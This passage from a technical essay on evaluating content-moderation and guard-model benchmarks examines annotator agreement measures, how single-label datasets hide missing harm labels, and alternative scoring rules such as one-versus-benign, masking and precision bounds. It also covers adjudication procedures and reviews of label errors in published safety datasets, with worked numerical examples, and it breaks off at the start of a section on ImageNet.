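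To check the models, Wang and colleagues had 34 crowdworkers label 1,000 of the posts, with three workers per post. The table shows average agreement between pairs of workers and between pairs of models. Positive agreement is a rough estimate, calculated with the formula above from the workers' average raw agreement and kappa.

| Category | Raw agreement, workers | Kappa, workers | Positive agreement, workers (estimated) | Kappa, models |
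|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 82.9% | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 91.3% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Sensationalism | 68.3% | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Speculation | 67.9% | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Satire | 92.1% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

Satire has the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa. The workers agreed on 92 per cent of posts mainly because few posts are satirical. When one worker marked a post as satire, another usually didn't.

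Kappa and positive agreement rank the middle categories differently. Workers had a higher kappa for hate speech than for speculation, but a lower positive agreement. Speculation is much more common, so two workers would more often both mark it by chance, and kappa corrects for those matches. Positive agreement is the right comparison for a detector's F1, because neither corrects for chance. Kappa is better for judging whether annotators can recognise a category at all.

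Agreement between workers varied widely across batches of 25 posts, with kappa for hate speech ranging from −0.02 to 0.65. The paper's introduction reports a mean alpha of 0.62 for human annotators, calculated from only the best set of annotations in each category. The best of 193 small sets would show high agreement even if most of the variation were luck. Averaged over all the sets, alpha was only 0.18 for hate speech and 0.11 for satire.

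The majority vote of three models agreed with the workers' majority vote more than individual workers agreed with each other. For conspiracy, the average kappa was 0.62 between the majority votes and 0.43 between workers. The figures were 0.43 and 0.32 for hate speech, and 0.23 and 0.16 for satire.

Some of the disagreement between workers was political. Conservative workers were more likely to mark hate speech and slightly less likely to mark speculation. Wang and colleagues find these differences statistically significant, but their tests treat about 3,000 judgements as independent even though the judgements came from only 34 people, six of them conservative. The pattern may be real, but a few unusual workers could also have produced it.

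Wang and colleagues conclude that models label more consistently than people because models agree with each other more. Consistent labels aren't necessarily more accurate, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, two leading models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.60 on a set of 90 items, while two people reached 0.17. Every pair of models agreed more closely than any model agreed with a person. According to the study, checking the models only against each other would have overestimated their reliability threefold.

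### False disagreement and false agreement on one-answer forms

On a form that accepts only one harm per post, agreement partly measures how annotators choose between the harms they see. Suppose two annotators both see harms A and B in every post, and each independently picks A 70 per cent of the time. They both pick A in 49 per cent of posts and both pick B in 9 per cent, so they match in 58 per cent. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is 0 even though the annotators see the same harms in every post.

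In a more realistic dataset, only some posts contain both harms, as in the earlier example, where 100 posts contained only A, 60 only B and 40 both. Suppose two annotators see every harm but can give only one label per post, and each picks A 70 per cent of the time in the mixed posts. Their kappa is 0.82. If the form had allowed several answers, kappa would have been 1.

Now suppose that, under the guidelines, A is more serious than B and annotators must pick the more serious harm. The annotators choose A in all 40 mixed posts, and kappa rises to 1. The labels are no more complete, since each mixed post is still missing one label. But all 40 missing labels are now for B, so B's labelling rate drops from 0.72 to 0.60. If all 200 posts contained both harms except for a few with only B, kappa would still be 1, and the dataset would omit almost every instance of B.

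*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has high agreement of this kind. This benchmark covers the reasoning that language models write out before they comply with harmful requests. Each sentence gets exactly one of 16 labels, such as breaking a harmful task into steps or providing harmful technical details. Two groups of four annotators reached Fleiss' kappas of 0.74 and 0.80. They had all passed a screening test on telling similar labels apart, which probably raised their agreement.

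Kakkar and colleagues argue that allowing several labels per sentence mixes up distinct behaviours. Their scheme of one label per sentence works for identifying the main role each sentence plays. But a sentence that lists the steps of a crime in technical detail fits two of their definitions, and a kappa of 0.80 doesn't measure how many such sentences lost a label.

Multi-label annotation lets annotators mark every harm they notice in a post instead of choosing one, but agreement still does not show that the labels are complete. Kappa depends only on what the annotators marked. If the 966 posts that neither annotator marked as scams included 100 subtle scams, kappa would still be 0.29. Two annotators who both recognise only blatant scams can have a kappa of 1 and miss every subtle one.

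Disagreement, however, can show that labels are missing. In the scam example, each annotator marked 20 posts, and together they marked 34 different posts. If all their marks are correct, each found at most 59 per cent of the scams. For adult content, the corresponding limit is 50 out of 64, or 78 per cent. Agreement therefore gives an upper limit on the share of harmful posts that a single annotator labels, but no lower limit.

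A developer needs posts with known harms to test whether annotators overlook them. Tonneau and colleagues hid four such posts in each batch of 2,500 tweets, two with hate speech and two with scams or adult content. An annotator who missed any of the four had to redo the batch. This catches careless annotators, but four posts are too few to measure how often annotators miss harms, and harms chosen as test items may be easier to spot than typical ones.

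### Options for an unreliable category

When agreement on a category is low, the best remedy depends on why the annotators disagree. If they understand the category differently, a sharper definition can help. Wang and colleagues' definition of hate speech includes false statements that damage a person's reputation, which many people would call defamation. An annotator who relied on the ordinary meaning of "hate speech" would leave such posts unmarked. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* recommends using fewer labels, writing criteria as conditions that annotators can check, and requiring a minimum level of human agreement before scoring any model. A definition can also raise agreement by telling annotators to mark only one of two harms when both are present, so developers should check that new guidelines still let annotators mark every harm that applies.

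Merging two neighbouring categories helps if annotators agree that a post is harmful but confuse the two. It also makes detectors look better. When Kakkar and colleagues reduced their 16 labels to harmful and safe, the macro-F1 of simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations rose from 0.46–0.50 to above 0.85. Part of such a rise comes only from the task being easier. After merging, the labels can't show that a post contained both of the original harms, though a detector also can't lose points for reporting both.

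A developer can also keep the category and report the uncertainty in its agreement score. The scam example has 1,000 posts, but positive agreement depends only on the 34 that at least one annotator marked. The 95 per cent confidence interval for scams runs from about 0.15 to 0.50, compared with 0.61 to 0.81 for adult content. In a medical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five obstetricians judged 20 recordings of fetal heart rates, and positive agreement was 0.66, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.86. The researchers found that studies in that field seldom report intervals.

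Intervals reflect only the number of posts and annotators, so researchers can repeat the analysis with different rules for combining votes to see whether the result depends on the rule. Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed scams much more often than hate speech, but worried that unreliable scam labels might have caused the difference. They repeated the comparison with scams defined as tweets that one, two or all three annotators marked, and the difference remained large each time.

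Dropping a category from the headline score makes sense when its labels are too noisy to rank detectors. In a macro-average over fourteen categories, a category with a human reference point of 0.30 has the same weight as one with 0.72, and chance may determine which detector scores best on it. But annotators may agree least on rare and serious harms, and a developer whose detector does badly on them has a reason to call the labels unreliable. It is safer to set the rule for dropping categories before seeing any detector's results, and to keep publishing the dropped category's own score. Menzner and Leidner similarly think researchers should choose agreement measures in advance, rather than pick the one that gives the most favourable result.

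### Keeping the share of annotators

A dataset can use soft labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each category, instead of converting their votes to yes or no. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) used soft labels to train two moderation classifiers for Polish. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and each text received an average of seven or eight ratings.

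Their main reason is that disagreement carries information. Whether a text is harmful can depend on context, culture and personal moral judgement, and Polish slang often makes the intent unclear. A text that 66 per cent of volunteers consider hateful should therefore not get the same label as one that everybody agrees on. Soft labels also let the people who use the detector choose the majority rule later, and so decide how cautious it should be. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, also criticises the usual assumption that every item has one true label.

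Precision, recall and F1 still need yes/no labels. To get them, Wróbel and colleagues count a category as present if at least 60 per cent of the volunteers marked it, which they describe as majority consensus. At this cut-off, the 3,104 harmful texts have 3,401 labels, or about 1.1 each. A lower cut-off would probably give more texts a second label.

The cut-off brings back the problem that soft labels were meant to avoid. If four of seven volunteers (57 per cent) mark a text as hateful, hate is labelled absent in the test set, but if five of eight (63 per cent) do, it is labelled present. A detector that correctly flags a harm most volunteers saw can therefore appear to have produced a false positive.

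The detector's own threshold makes this worse. Wróbel and colleagues train the detector to predict the share of volunteers, but count any prediction of 0.5 or more as a report. A detector that predicted every share perfectly would score the 57 per cent text at 0.57, report hate, and be marked wrong, as it would for every share from 50 to just under 60 per cent. Their other measure, the typical difference between predicted and actual shares, doesn't have this fault and is about 0.12 for the larger model.

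Agreement figures can describe how often annotators gave the same answer without assuming that one label is correct. Wróbel and colleagues publish none because they think such figures do assume this. Menzner and Leidner recommend them while accepting that disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in interpretation. Without agreement figures, users can't tell how reliable each category is. The larger Bielik Guard model has an F1 of 0.67 for hate and 0.92 for sexual content. Wróbel and colleagues suspect that hate scores lower because it is subjective, and agreement figures for each category would let them check.

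Disagreement between annotators is not always informative. A soft label of 0.4 could mean that 40 per cent of annotators found the text harmful after careful thought, or that 60 per cent overlooked a harm they would otherwise have marked. *Consistency is Key* (2023) proposes asking the same annotators again after some time. If they repeat their answers, their disagreement probably reflects a real difference of opinion rather than inconsistency. The study found that researchers working on language very rarely report how consistent annotators are with their own earlier answers.

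It is also unclear how much soft labels improve a detector. Wróbel and colleagues leave comparing soft and yes/no labels on the same texts to future work. Soft labels need a form that accepts several answers, because the shares from a one-answer form don't show how many annotators saw each harm.

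## Scoring rules that allow for missing labels

A researcher who has only the published labels can still choose which mismatches to count as errors. In the example with 1,000 posts, the detector flagged 180 posts as threats, of which 96 were labelled as threats and 84 were apparent false positives. Suppose each post has only one label, with 120 labelled as threats, 300 as another harm and 580 as benign. Of the 84 apparent false positives, 70 are labelled as another harm and 14 as benign. The 70 are doubtful because a post labelled as an insult may also contain a threat, while the 14 are more likely to be real mistakes.

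### One-versus-all and one-versus-benign

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's first guard model, describes two ways to score a detector on one category at a time. Under one-versus-all, posts labelled with the category are positives and all other posts are negatives, including those labelled with other harms. Under one-versus-benign, the researcher leaves out posts labelled only with other harms, so all the negatives are benign. The detector's precision for threats is 96/180, or 0.533, under the first rule and 96/110, or 0.873, under the second. Its recall is 0.80 under both, because the positives are the same 120 posts.

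One-versus-all gives the right answer if the labels are complete or the categories never overlap. Llama Guard's data doesn't clearly meet either condition. The counts for its six harms and for safe prompts add up to 13,997, the total number of prompts, so each prompt has one label. The definitions settle some overlaps, since "criminal planning" applies only when no other harm fits. But a request for help buying an illegal gun to attack a minority fits both the weapons category and the violence and hate category.

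Inan and colleagues introduced one-versus-benign because of mismatched categories, not missing labels. Moderation services such as OpenAI's return scores for their own fixed categories, and the researchers saw no straightforward way to match these to the categories in their own dataset. They used one-versus-benign for the services and one-versus-all for Llama Guard, whose prompt can name a single category to look for. Llama Guard was therefore scored under the stricter rule in the comparison by category. It still did better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.857 for violence and hate in prompts, against 0.666 for OpenAI's service.

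Inan and colleagues warn that one-versus-benign can give optimistic results because it may remove hard negatives, which are posts that resemble the category but don't belong to it. For example, a furious insult is easier to mistake for a threat than a recipe is. Dropping negatives also raises the score of random guessing. Only 166 of the 13,997 prompts are about illegal weapons, so random guessing gets an area of about 0.012 under one-versus-all, but 0.022 when the other harmful prompts are removed.

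A detector can easily raise its one-versus-benign score by reporting too many harms. Suppose it recognises every harmful post but can't tell harms apart, so it reports every category on each one. In the 1,000-post example, it would report threats on all 420 posts with a recorded harm. If the benign labels are right, its true precision for threats is 200/420, or 0.48, but one-versus-benign gives it a perfect score in every category. One-versus-all gives it 0.29 for threats, but under that rule a detector can gain by reporting only the harm an annotator would have picked, even when others are present.

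The choice between the rules can decide whether a model looks competent. *ShieldGemma* (2024), which presents a set of guard models from Google, uses one-versus-all and reports that GPT-4 flagged 76 per cent of the hate speech examples as harassment. That is about 680 of 895 examples, but only 239 examples in the whole test set are labelled as harassment. Even if all 141 examples with several labels were both hate speech and harassment, one-versus-all would count 539 of these flags as errors, and GPT-4's precision for harassment could not exceed 0.31. One-versus-benign would leave those 539 flags out of the score.

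The paper concludes that GPT-4 is weak at distinguishing harms, which is probably part of the explanation. But its definition of harassment includes abusive content that targets another individual, so a racial slur aimed at one person fits both harassment and hate speech, while a generalisation about an ethnic group fits only hate speech. The labels don't show how many of the 539 are of each kind.

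### Current practice

Papers still use one-versus-all scoring, often without naming it. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents a guard model for images, treats each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative. Each of its 2,454 test images has exactly one label. GPT-4o found 87 per cent of the 118 images labelled as violence, but its published false positive rate implies about 111 false positives, so roughly half of its reports of violence were counted as wrong. The test set also has 1,155 images in a class for weapons or substance abuse, and a picture of a man shooting at a crowd would fit both that class and violence.

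Tan and colleagues' F1 scores for each category also count a reported category as wrong when the labels lack it. *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (Praharaj and Kasundra, 2025) scores Llama Guard models with micro-F1, which does the same. Praharaj and Kasundra reduce the risk of missing labels by generating texts that each violate at least two or three categories and keeping only those for which at least two of three language models confirmed the intended labels.

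It is hard to find a guard model evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that mentions one-versus-benign scoring by name. Mo and colleagues do almost the reverse on GuardZoo. They calculate category F1 only on posts with at least one recorded harm, to measure how well a model sorts harms separately from whether it notices them. This is reasonable for GuardZoo, which is multi-label. On a single-label dataset, it would keep the least reliable negatives, which are posts labelled with another harm, and discard the benign posts, which are the most reliable. In the 1,000-post example, it would count the 70 doubtful reports as errors and ignore the 14 on benign posts, giving a precision of 96/166, or 0.578.

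### Masking unknown labels

Masking means leaving a category out of a post's score when the label for that category is unknown, while still scoring the post's other categories. Masking requires a dataset that distinguishes "absent" from "not checked", and few datasets do.

OpenAI's moderation test set has missing labels. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) released it with *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. It contains 1,680 samples with labels for eight categories, and a sample can belong to several. According to the dataset's description, reproduced in *OpenAI Moderation API Validation Dataset*, each label is a yes/no flag, and if a category is missing from a sample's record, its label is unknown. Suppose a sample is labeled yes for hate and no for sexual content, and has no entry for violence. If a detector flags the sample for hate and violence, its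 precision is 1 with masking, which leaves unknown labels out of the score, and 0.5 if the missing entry is counted as "no".

Masking is reliable only if the known labels are a representative sample. If annotators checked for violence only in posts that looked violent, the known negatives would be unusually difficult, and the score would be a poor measure of how the detector performs on ordinary posts. Masking also ignores whatever the detector outputs where the label is unknown, so errors there don't lower its score.

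On a single-label dataset, every unmarked category of a harmful post is unknown. If the researcher assumes that annotators checked benign posts for every category, masking gives the same result as one-versus-benign. If the researcher treats the benign posts' labels as unknown too, no negatives remain, and every detector that finds a recorded harm has a precision of 1.

Later users of OpenAI's set have mostly ignored the gaps or not explained how they handled them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) divides all 1,680 samples into 1,158 safe and 522 unsafe. A sample with one missing label and no recorded harm could be either, so the split suggests that a missing label counted as "no". Zaratiana and colleagues describe the set only as a binary classification dataset. OpenAI's 2026 figures cover thirteen categories and refer to the same public data.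 Five of the thirteen, including illicit advice, are not among the public set's eight categories. The document doesn't explain how OpenAI handled the gaps or where it got the labels for those five.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, come closest to masking. They study when a moderation system should pass a decision to a human reviewer, and score each pair of a text and a labelled category as a separate test item. A category with no label produces no item, so it can't count against the model.

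Researchers can also use annotators' votes to decide which labels to mask. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds yes/no items from public moderation datasets. For BeaverTails and AEGIS 1.0, it counts a category as present if a majority of annotators marked it and absent only if nobody did. This leaves out categories that only a minority marked, which a plain majority vote would count as absent. The remaining items are probably easier than average, since annotators agreed more about them. A third dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, supplies 686,032 items. In it, any category not listed for a response counts as absent, so an answer labelled only as cybercrime becomes a "no" example for physical harm.

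### Credit for matching any recorded label

Under any-match scoring, a detector is right about a harmful post if at least one category it reports is among the recorded ones. Reporting extra categories can't lower the score, whether or not they are correct, so a model that lists all fourteen categories on every post scores 100 per cent.

Less blatant padding also works. Three random guesses from fourteen labels include a post's only recorded label 21 per cent of the time. If the post has two recorded labels, the guesses include at least one of them 40 per cent of the time.

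Allowing only one answer per post stops a detector from raising its score by listing extra categories. In Saffari and Pierri's TikTok audit, Gemini gave one category per video, so accepting a match with the annotators' second category raised its score from 29 to 54 per cent without rewarding long lists. However, the one-answer limit doesn't test whether a detector can find a second harm in the same post, and a detector can still score well by always choosing a common category. In Llama Guard's data, 58 per cent of the harmful prompts are labelled as criminal planning, so a model that always gives that answer gets 58 per cent of them right.

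On OpenAI's set, *Aegis2.0* (2025) relaxes the match in another way by accepting a predicted category that shares a broad theme with the recorded one. This helps when two category lists divide the same harm differently, but predicting an unrecorded harm with a different theme still counts as an error.

Jaccard similarity and Hamming loss, the share of category decisions that are wrong, penalise long lists. If a post has one recorded label, listing all fourteen categories gets a Jaccard score of 0.07 and a Hamming loss of 0.93. But if only one of the three harms in the neighbour prompt is recorded, a detector that correctly reports all three gets a Jaccard score of 0.33. It would get the same score if the other two reports were wrong, and no formula can distinguish these cases using only the recorded labels.

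Hamming loss can also make a weak detector look good, because most categories are absent from most posts. *X-Guard* (2025), which tests a multilingual guard system, reports a Hamming loss of 0.058 for Arabic, which means about 94 per cent of decisions were right. The macro-F1 for Arabic was only 0.157.

### Safe/unsafe verdicts and recall alone

Researchers can reduce category labels to safe or unsafe. Inan and colleagues use a detector's highest category score as its score for "unsafe", whether or not that category matches the label. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, uses binary scores because datasets and models define their categories too differently for a reliable comparison.

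Taking the highest score puts detectors with long category lists at a disadvantage. If each category has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a detector with six categories will wrongly flag 6 per cent of safe posts, and one with fourteen will wrongly flag 13 per cent.

The binary score can also rank detectors very differently from a category score. *Opir* gives both for four models on OpenAI's set. The largest Opir model had the lowest binary macro-F1 of the four, 0.61, but the highest category accuracy, 0.48. Gliner-Guard-Omni had the highest binary score, 0.68, and a category accuracy of 0.44. (The category figures depend on how the evaluation software treated the missing labels.)

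Binary labels require judgement too. Annotators of the Aegis 2.0 data could choose "needs caution", which was the majority label for 3,840 of 29,048 examples. The unsafe share is 52 per cent if a researcher counts these examples as safe and 65 per cent if they are counted as unsafe. Binary labels can also be wrong. *GuardReasoner* (2025) scores models on original and corrected labels, and the correction lowered Llama Guard 3's F1 on OpenAI's set from 79.7 to 77.7 per cent.

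Reporting recall alone is another way to avoid the apparent false positives. If the harms that annotators missed are random, measured recall is right on average. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports detection rates of this kind from 100 harmful prompt-answer pairs in each category. OpenAI's moderation model detected 46 per cent of the privacy pairs, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, in its strict setting, detected 93 per cent.

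A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1, so recall should be reported with the false positive rate. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which presents a dataset for testing guard models, reports both. In one of its tests, based on a university's policies, the detector LLM Guard had an average recall of 0.775 and an average false positive rate of 0.067, so its recall did not come from flagging everything.

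For the 1,000-post example, a researcher could report a recall of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 14/580, or 2.4 per cent, on benign posts. Neither figure relies on the doubtful labels. But they don't show whether the detector confuses threats with other harms, so a detector that reports every category on every harmful post would still get a recall of 1.00 and a false alarm rate of zero.

### Bounds on precision

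Instead of deciding how to count the 70 doubtful reports, a researcher can work out the precision for every possible answer. Let C be the number of reports that the labels confirm, D the number on posts with another recorded harm, and W the number on posts labelled benign. If the recorded threats and the benign labels are all correct, every report in C is right and every report in W is wrong. Those in D could be either. Therefore

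C / (C + D + W) ≤ true precision ≤ (C + D) / (C + D + W)

With C = 96, D = 70 and W = 14, precision is between 96/180 = 0.533 and 166/180 = 0.922. The true value in the example is 160/180 = 0.889. The table compares this range with the results of the rules that produce a single figure.

| Rule | Counted as right | Counted as wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-all | 96 | 84 | 0.533 |
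| Only posts with a recorded harm | 96 | 70 | 0.578 |
| One-versus-benign | 96 | 14 | 0.873 |
| True labels | 160 | 20 | 0.889 |

One-versus-benign comes very close to the true precision here only because the 70 reports it leaves out contain nearly the same share of real threats as the 110 it keeps. In the example, 64 of the 70 are real, or 91 per cent, compared with 87 per cent of the 110. If the detector often mistook insults for threats, only 20 of the 70 might be real. The true precision would then be 116/180, or 0.644, but one-versus-benign would still give 0.873.

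The two shares need not be similar. The share among the 110 depends on how the detector handles ordinary posts, while the share among the 70 depends on how often threats occur with other harms and whether the detector can tell them apart. One-versus-benign scoring always gives a figure between the two bounds, but that figure can be too high or too low.

The upper bound also depends on the benign labels. Single-label annotation can leave a harmful post labelled benign, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' Mastodon data. If the 14 reports on benign posts might also be right, the upper bound rises to 1. Threats recorded by mistake would reduce the lower bound.

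Bounds on recall are wider, because the posts that the detector didn't flag may also include unrecorded threats. In the example, the detector didn't flag 230 posts with another recorded harm. Recall is lowest, at 96/350 or 0.27, if all 230 contain threats and none of the 70 flagged posts do. It is highest, at 166/190 or 0.87, if all 70 contain threats and none of the 230 do.

Two detectors with overlapping precision bounds can be easier to compare than the bounds suggest if they flagged many of the same doubtful posts. Suppose a second detector makes 150 reports, of which 90 are confirmed, 40 are doubtful because the post has another recorded harm, and 20 are on benign posts. Its precision is between 0.60 and 0.87, and the two detectors' separate bounds would allow either to lead by more than 0.3. But if the first detector also flagged all 40 doubtful posts, any that are threats count as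 correct for both. The first detector's precision can then be at most 0.11 lower or 0.10 higher than the second's. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 30 doubtful posts that only the first detector flagged. The first detector is more precise than the second if more than 20 of these are threats, and less precise if fewer than 12 are.

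## Reviewing disputed detections and labelling a test set completely

In the 1,000-post example, we can tell from the published labels only that the detector's precision is between 0.533 and 0.922, because the labels don't show whether the 70 doubtful posts contain threats. People can find out by reading the posts, a further review called adjudication. This takes little work for a single detector, but the result depends on which posts the reviewers read and what they know about them.

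### Reviewing a sample of detections

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the apparent false positives by category, and within each category by whether the post has another recorded harm or is labelled benign. Draw a random sample from each group, or take the whole group if it is small.
2. Mix in undisputed posts, including some that both the detector and the labels mark with the category and some that neither does.
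3. Show reviewers only the post and the category's definition, not the detector's output or the old label.
4. Have two reviewers answer separately whether the post contains the harm, with "can't tell" as a third option. A third person settles disagreements.
5. Report the estimate with an interval, and the number of posts that nobody could decide.

If reviewers saw only disputed posts, they could guess that a detector had flagged all of them. Including undisputed posts also tests the old labels, since a reviewer may decide that a post labelled as a threat is not one.

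Hiding earlier answers matters because people tend to agree with an answer they are shown. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a study of search in Brazilian legal documents, describes two older collections in which language models had graded how relevant each document was to a query. For one collection, an expert reviewed the model's grades and agreed with all of them, which the collection's developers attributed partly to confirmation bias. For the other, researchers graded a sample by hand, and their agreement with the model was only 0.31 (kappa). The two collections also contained different documents, so bias may not explain all of the difference.

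In the 1,000-post example, the labels confirm 96 of the detector's 180 reports. Reviewers read a random 35 of the 70 doubtful ones and all 14 on posts labelled benign. They uphold 32 of the 35 and none of the 14. If group s contains N posts, of which reviewers read n and uphold u, then

estimated precision = (confirmed reports + sum over groups of N × u/n) / all reports

This gives (96 + 70 × 32/35 + 0) / 180 = 160/180, or 0.889.

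The Wilson method, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of 0.78 to 0.97 for 32 out of 35. Applying that interval to all 70 posts gives a detector precision between 0.84 and 0.91. The formula does not account for reviewers having already read half of the 70, and an exact calculation gives 0.85 to 0.91. If they had read only 10 of the 70 and upheld 9, the interval for precision would be 0.77 to 0.92.

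The estimate assumes that the 96 confirmed reports are right. If reviewers rejected one in twenty of those as well, the estimate would fall to 0.86.

Reviewers can also separate missing labels from wrong ones if they judge the recorded harm as well as the detected one. For a post labelled as an insult and flagged as a threat, there are four possible outcomes:

| Insult (recorded) | Threat (detected) | Conclusion |
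|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The threat label is missing and the detection is right |
| Absent | Present | The insult label is wrong, the threat label is missing and the detection is right |
| Present | Absent | The detection is wrong |
| Absent | Absent | The insult label and the detection are both wrong |

### Why the review inflates recall

Suppose the reviewers go on to read all 70 doubtful posts and confirm 64 threats. If the developer adds these to the labels, the dataset has 184 recorded threats, of which the detector found 160. Measured recall is then 160/184, or 0.87, but true recall is 0.80. The corrected labels therefore give a less accurate measurement than the original ones, which gave the correct recall of 96/120 because annotators had recorded threats at random.

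The dataset originally lacked labels for 80 threats. The review added labels for the 64 that the detector had flagged, but for none of the 16 it had missed. F1 is too high, at 0.88 instead of 0.84.

To correct this, reviewers must also read posts that the detector did not flag. In the example, 796 unflagged posts have no threat label. Of these, 230 have another recorded harm and 566 are labelled benign. Suppose the 16 missing threats are all among the 230. If reviewers read a random 100 of the 230 and find 7 threats, the estimated total is 200 threats and the estimated recall is 0.80, with an interval of about 0.74 to 0.83.

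The benign posts add further uncertainty. If reviewers read 100 of them and find no threats, up to about 3 per cent of the 566 could still contain one. At 3 per cent, there would be 17 more threats and recall would be 0.74. Reviewers would have to read 200 extra posts for even this rough estimate of recall, compared with only 49 for the precision estimate.

### Missing, wrong and debatable labels in safety datasets

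Reviews of safety datasets have found many doubtful labels, but the count depends on how many reviewers must agree that a label is wrong. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on HOCON34k, a dataset of readers' comments from German newspapers labelled as hate speech or not. Four people who had worked on the dataset re-annotated 91 of the test comments. Each disagreed with between 16 and 26 of the labels (18 to 29 per cent), but all four rejected the label in only 5 cases (5 per cent).

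Weber and colleagues project from the 5 cases that 78 to 96 of the 1,592 test comments have wrong labels. That range is far too narrow for a sample of 91. If the sample was random, the 95 per cent interval is about 2 to 12 per cent, or 38 to 195 comments.

The four reviewers said that 18, 21, 42 and 45 of the 91 comments, respectively, did not have enough context to be judged, which suggests that they also differed about how much context a judgement needs.

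CRADLE Bench (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 600 Reddit test posts that mental health professionals labelled for seven kinds of crisis, such as self-harm, rape and domestic violence. Byun and colleagues sent 131 of the posts to a psychologist because the original labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. The psychologist decided whether to keep or revise each label. Byun and colleagues don't report how many labels changed, so readers can't tell how many of these disagreements were due to labelling errors.

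Some of those disagreements come from the labelling rules. CRADLE Bench is multi-label, but when closely related crises occur in one event, annotators record only the most severe. For one post about a past sexual assault, the clinicians recorded rape, while GPT and Claude reported both rape and sexual harassment. The harassment label counts as an error, although Byun and colleagues explain that the rule is there to avoid redundant tags. A reviewer might uphold the detection if asked whether the post describes sexual harassment, but would reject it if asked whether the guidelines call for that label. Developers therefore have to choose the question before the review starts, depending on whether they are testing what the detector can recognise or whether it follows the guidelines.

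Developers sometimes review their own model's errors. Zaratiana and colleagues inspected some of the cases where GLiGuard's output didn't match the safe/unsafe labels in five test sets, and concluded that a substantial share were due to wrong labels. Some of their examples are convincing. A request for help finding a hit man was labelled safe, and a question about how to "wipe out the competition" was labelled unsafe. Others can't be settled, such as the fragment "Yes, that is the one", which an annotator had labelled unsafe after reading the whole conversation.

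However, they publish no counts, and the reviewers knew what their own model had answered. They also reviewed only the cases where GLiGuard disagreed with the label, so wherever it repeated a wrong label, its answer still counts as correct. They may be right that its actual false positive rate is lower than the benchmarks indicate, but these examples can't show how much lower.

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had six students label 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a large dataset of prompts to chatbots, without seeing the original labels. After reducing the answers to safe or harmful, they found that 27.5 per cent of the new labels differed from the originals. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2 per cent of the prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3 per cent.

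The 27.5 per cent is not an error rate for WildGuardMix as a whole, because Ferrao and colleagues deliberately picked hard prompts, to which three small classifiers together had given a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Seven in ten were adversarial, for example with a harmful request hidden in a story. The students also disagreed, with a kappa of 0.55. If about half of the prompts are harmful, two students gave different answers on roughly 22 per cent of the prompts. That is not far below 27.5 per cent, so much of the relabelling may be ordinary disagreement. Still, the new labels seem somewhat better, because a classifier trained on them reached an F1 of 0.811 on other datasets, compared with 0.800 for one trained on the original labels for the same prompts.

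The reviews of HOCON34k, GLiGuard's errors and WildGuardMix all concern binary labels, so they can't show how often a second harm goes unrecorded. Larger studies of search results and photographs come closer to answering that question.

### Search results that people prefer to the recorded answer

MS MARCO is a collection of search queries and 8.8 million passages from web pages, which researchers use to compare search systems. Its annotators saw ten passages per query and marked one that contained an answer. Nobody asked them to mark every such passage, and 94 per cent of the 6,980 queries in its development set have only one marked passage. The leaderboard gives a system 1 point for a query if it ranks the marked passage first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and averages the points. A system that ranks a better but unmarked passage first therefore loses at least half a point on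 that query, much as a detector loses precision when it correctly flags a harm missing from the labels.

In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021) tested whether the recorded passages were the best. For each query, they compared the recorded passage with the top passage from a system then ranked 30th on the leaderboard. The two differed for 5,112 queries. For each of these, a crowdworker saw both passages in random order and chose the one that answered the question better. Workers preferred the system's passage in 2,996 cases, or 58.6 per cent.

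As a check, the workers judged the 1,868 queries for which the system had ranked the recorded passage first. They preferred this passage to the system's second choice only 65.7 per cent of the time, so individual judgements were noisy. Arabzadeh and colleagues also included pairs with an obviously irrelevant passage and discarded the work of anyone who chose it. The comparison cost $1,720.

They then built better labels for 500 queries. For each query, they pooled the recorded passage with the top passages of eleven systems and had workers compare every pair. The passage that won most often became the new label. Scored against these labels, 16 leaderboard systems ranked in a noticeably different order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.65. Among the 16, the first system fell to seventh and the third rose to first. An imaginary system that always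 put the originally recorded passage first would have finished below twelve of them.

This is strong evidence that incomplete labels can misrank good systems, but the size of the effect may not be the same in harm detection, because workers chose the better of two passages, while a second harm deserves a label whenever it is present. Arabzadeh and colleagues also quote a closer parallel, an informal check by the developers of RocketQA, then the leading system. The developers read highly ranked passages that had no label and judged 70 per cent of them relevant.

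### ImageNet with several labels per image

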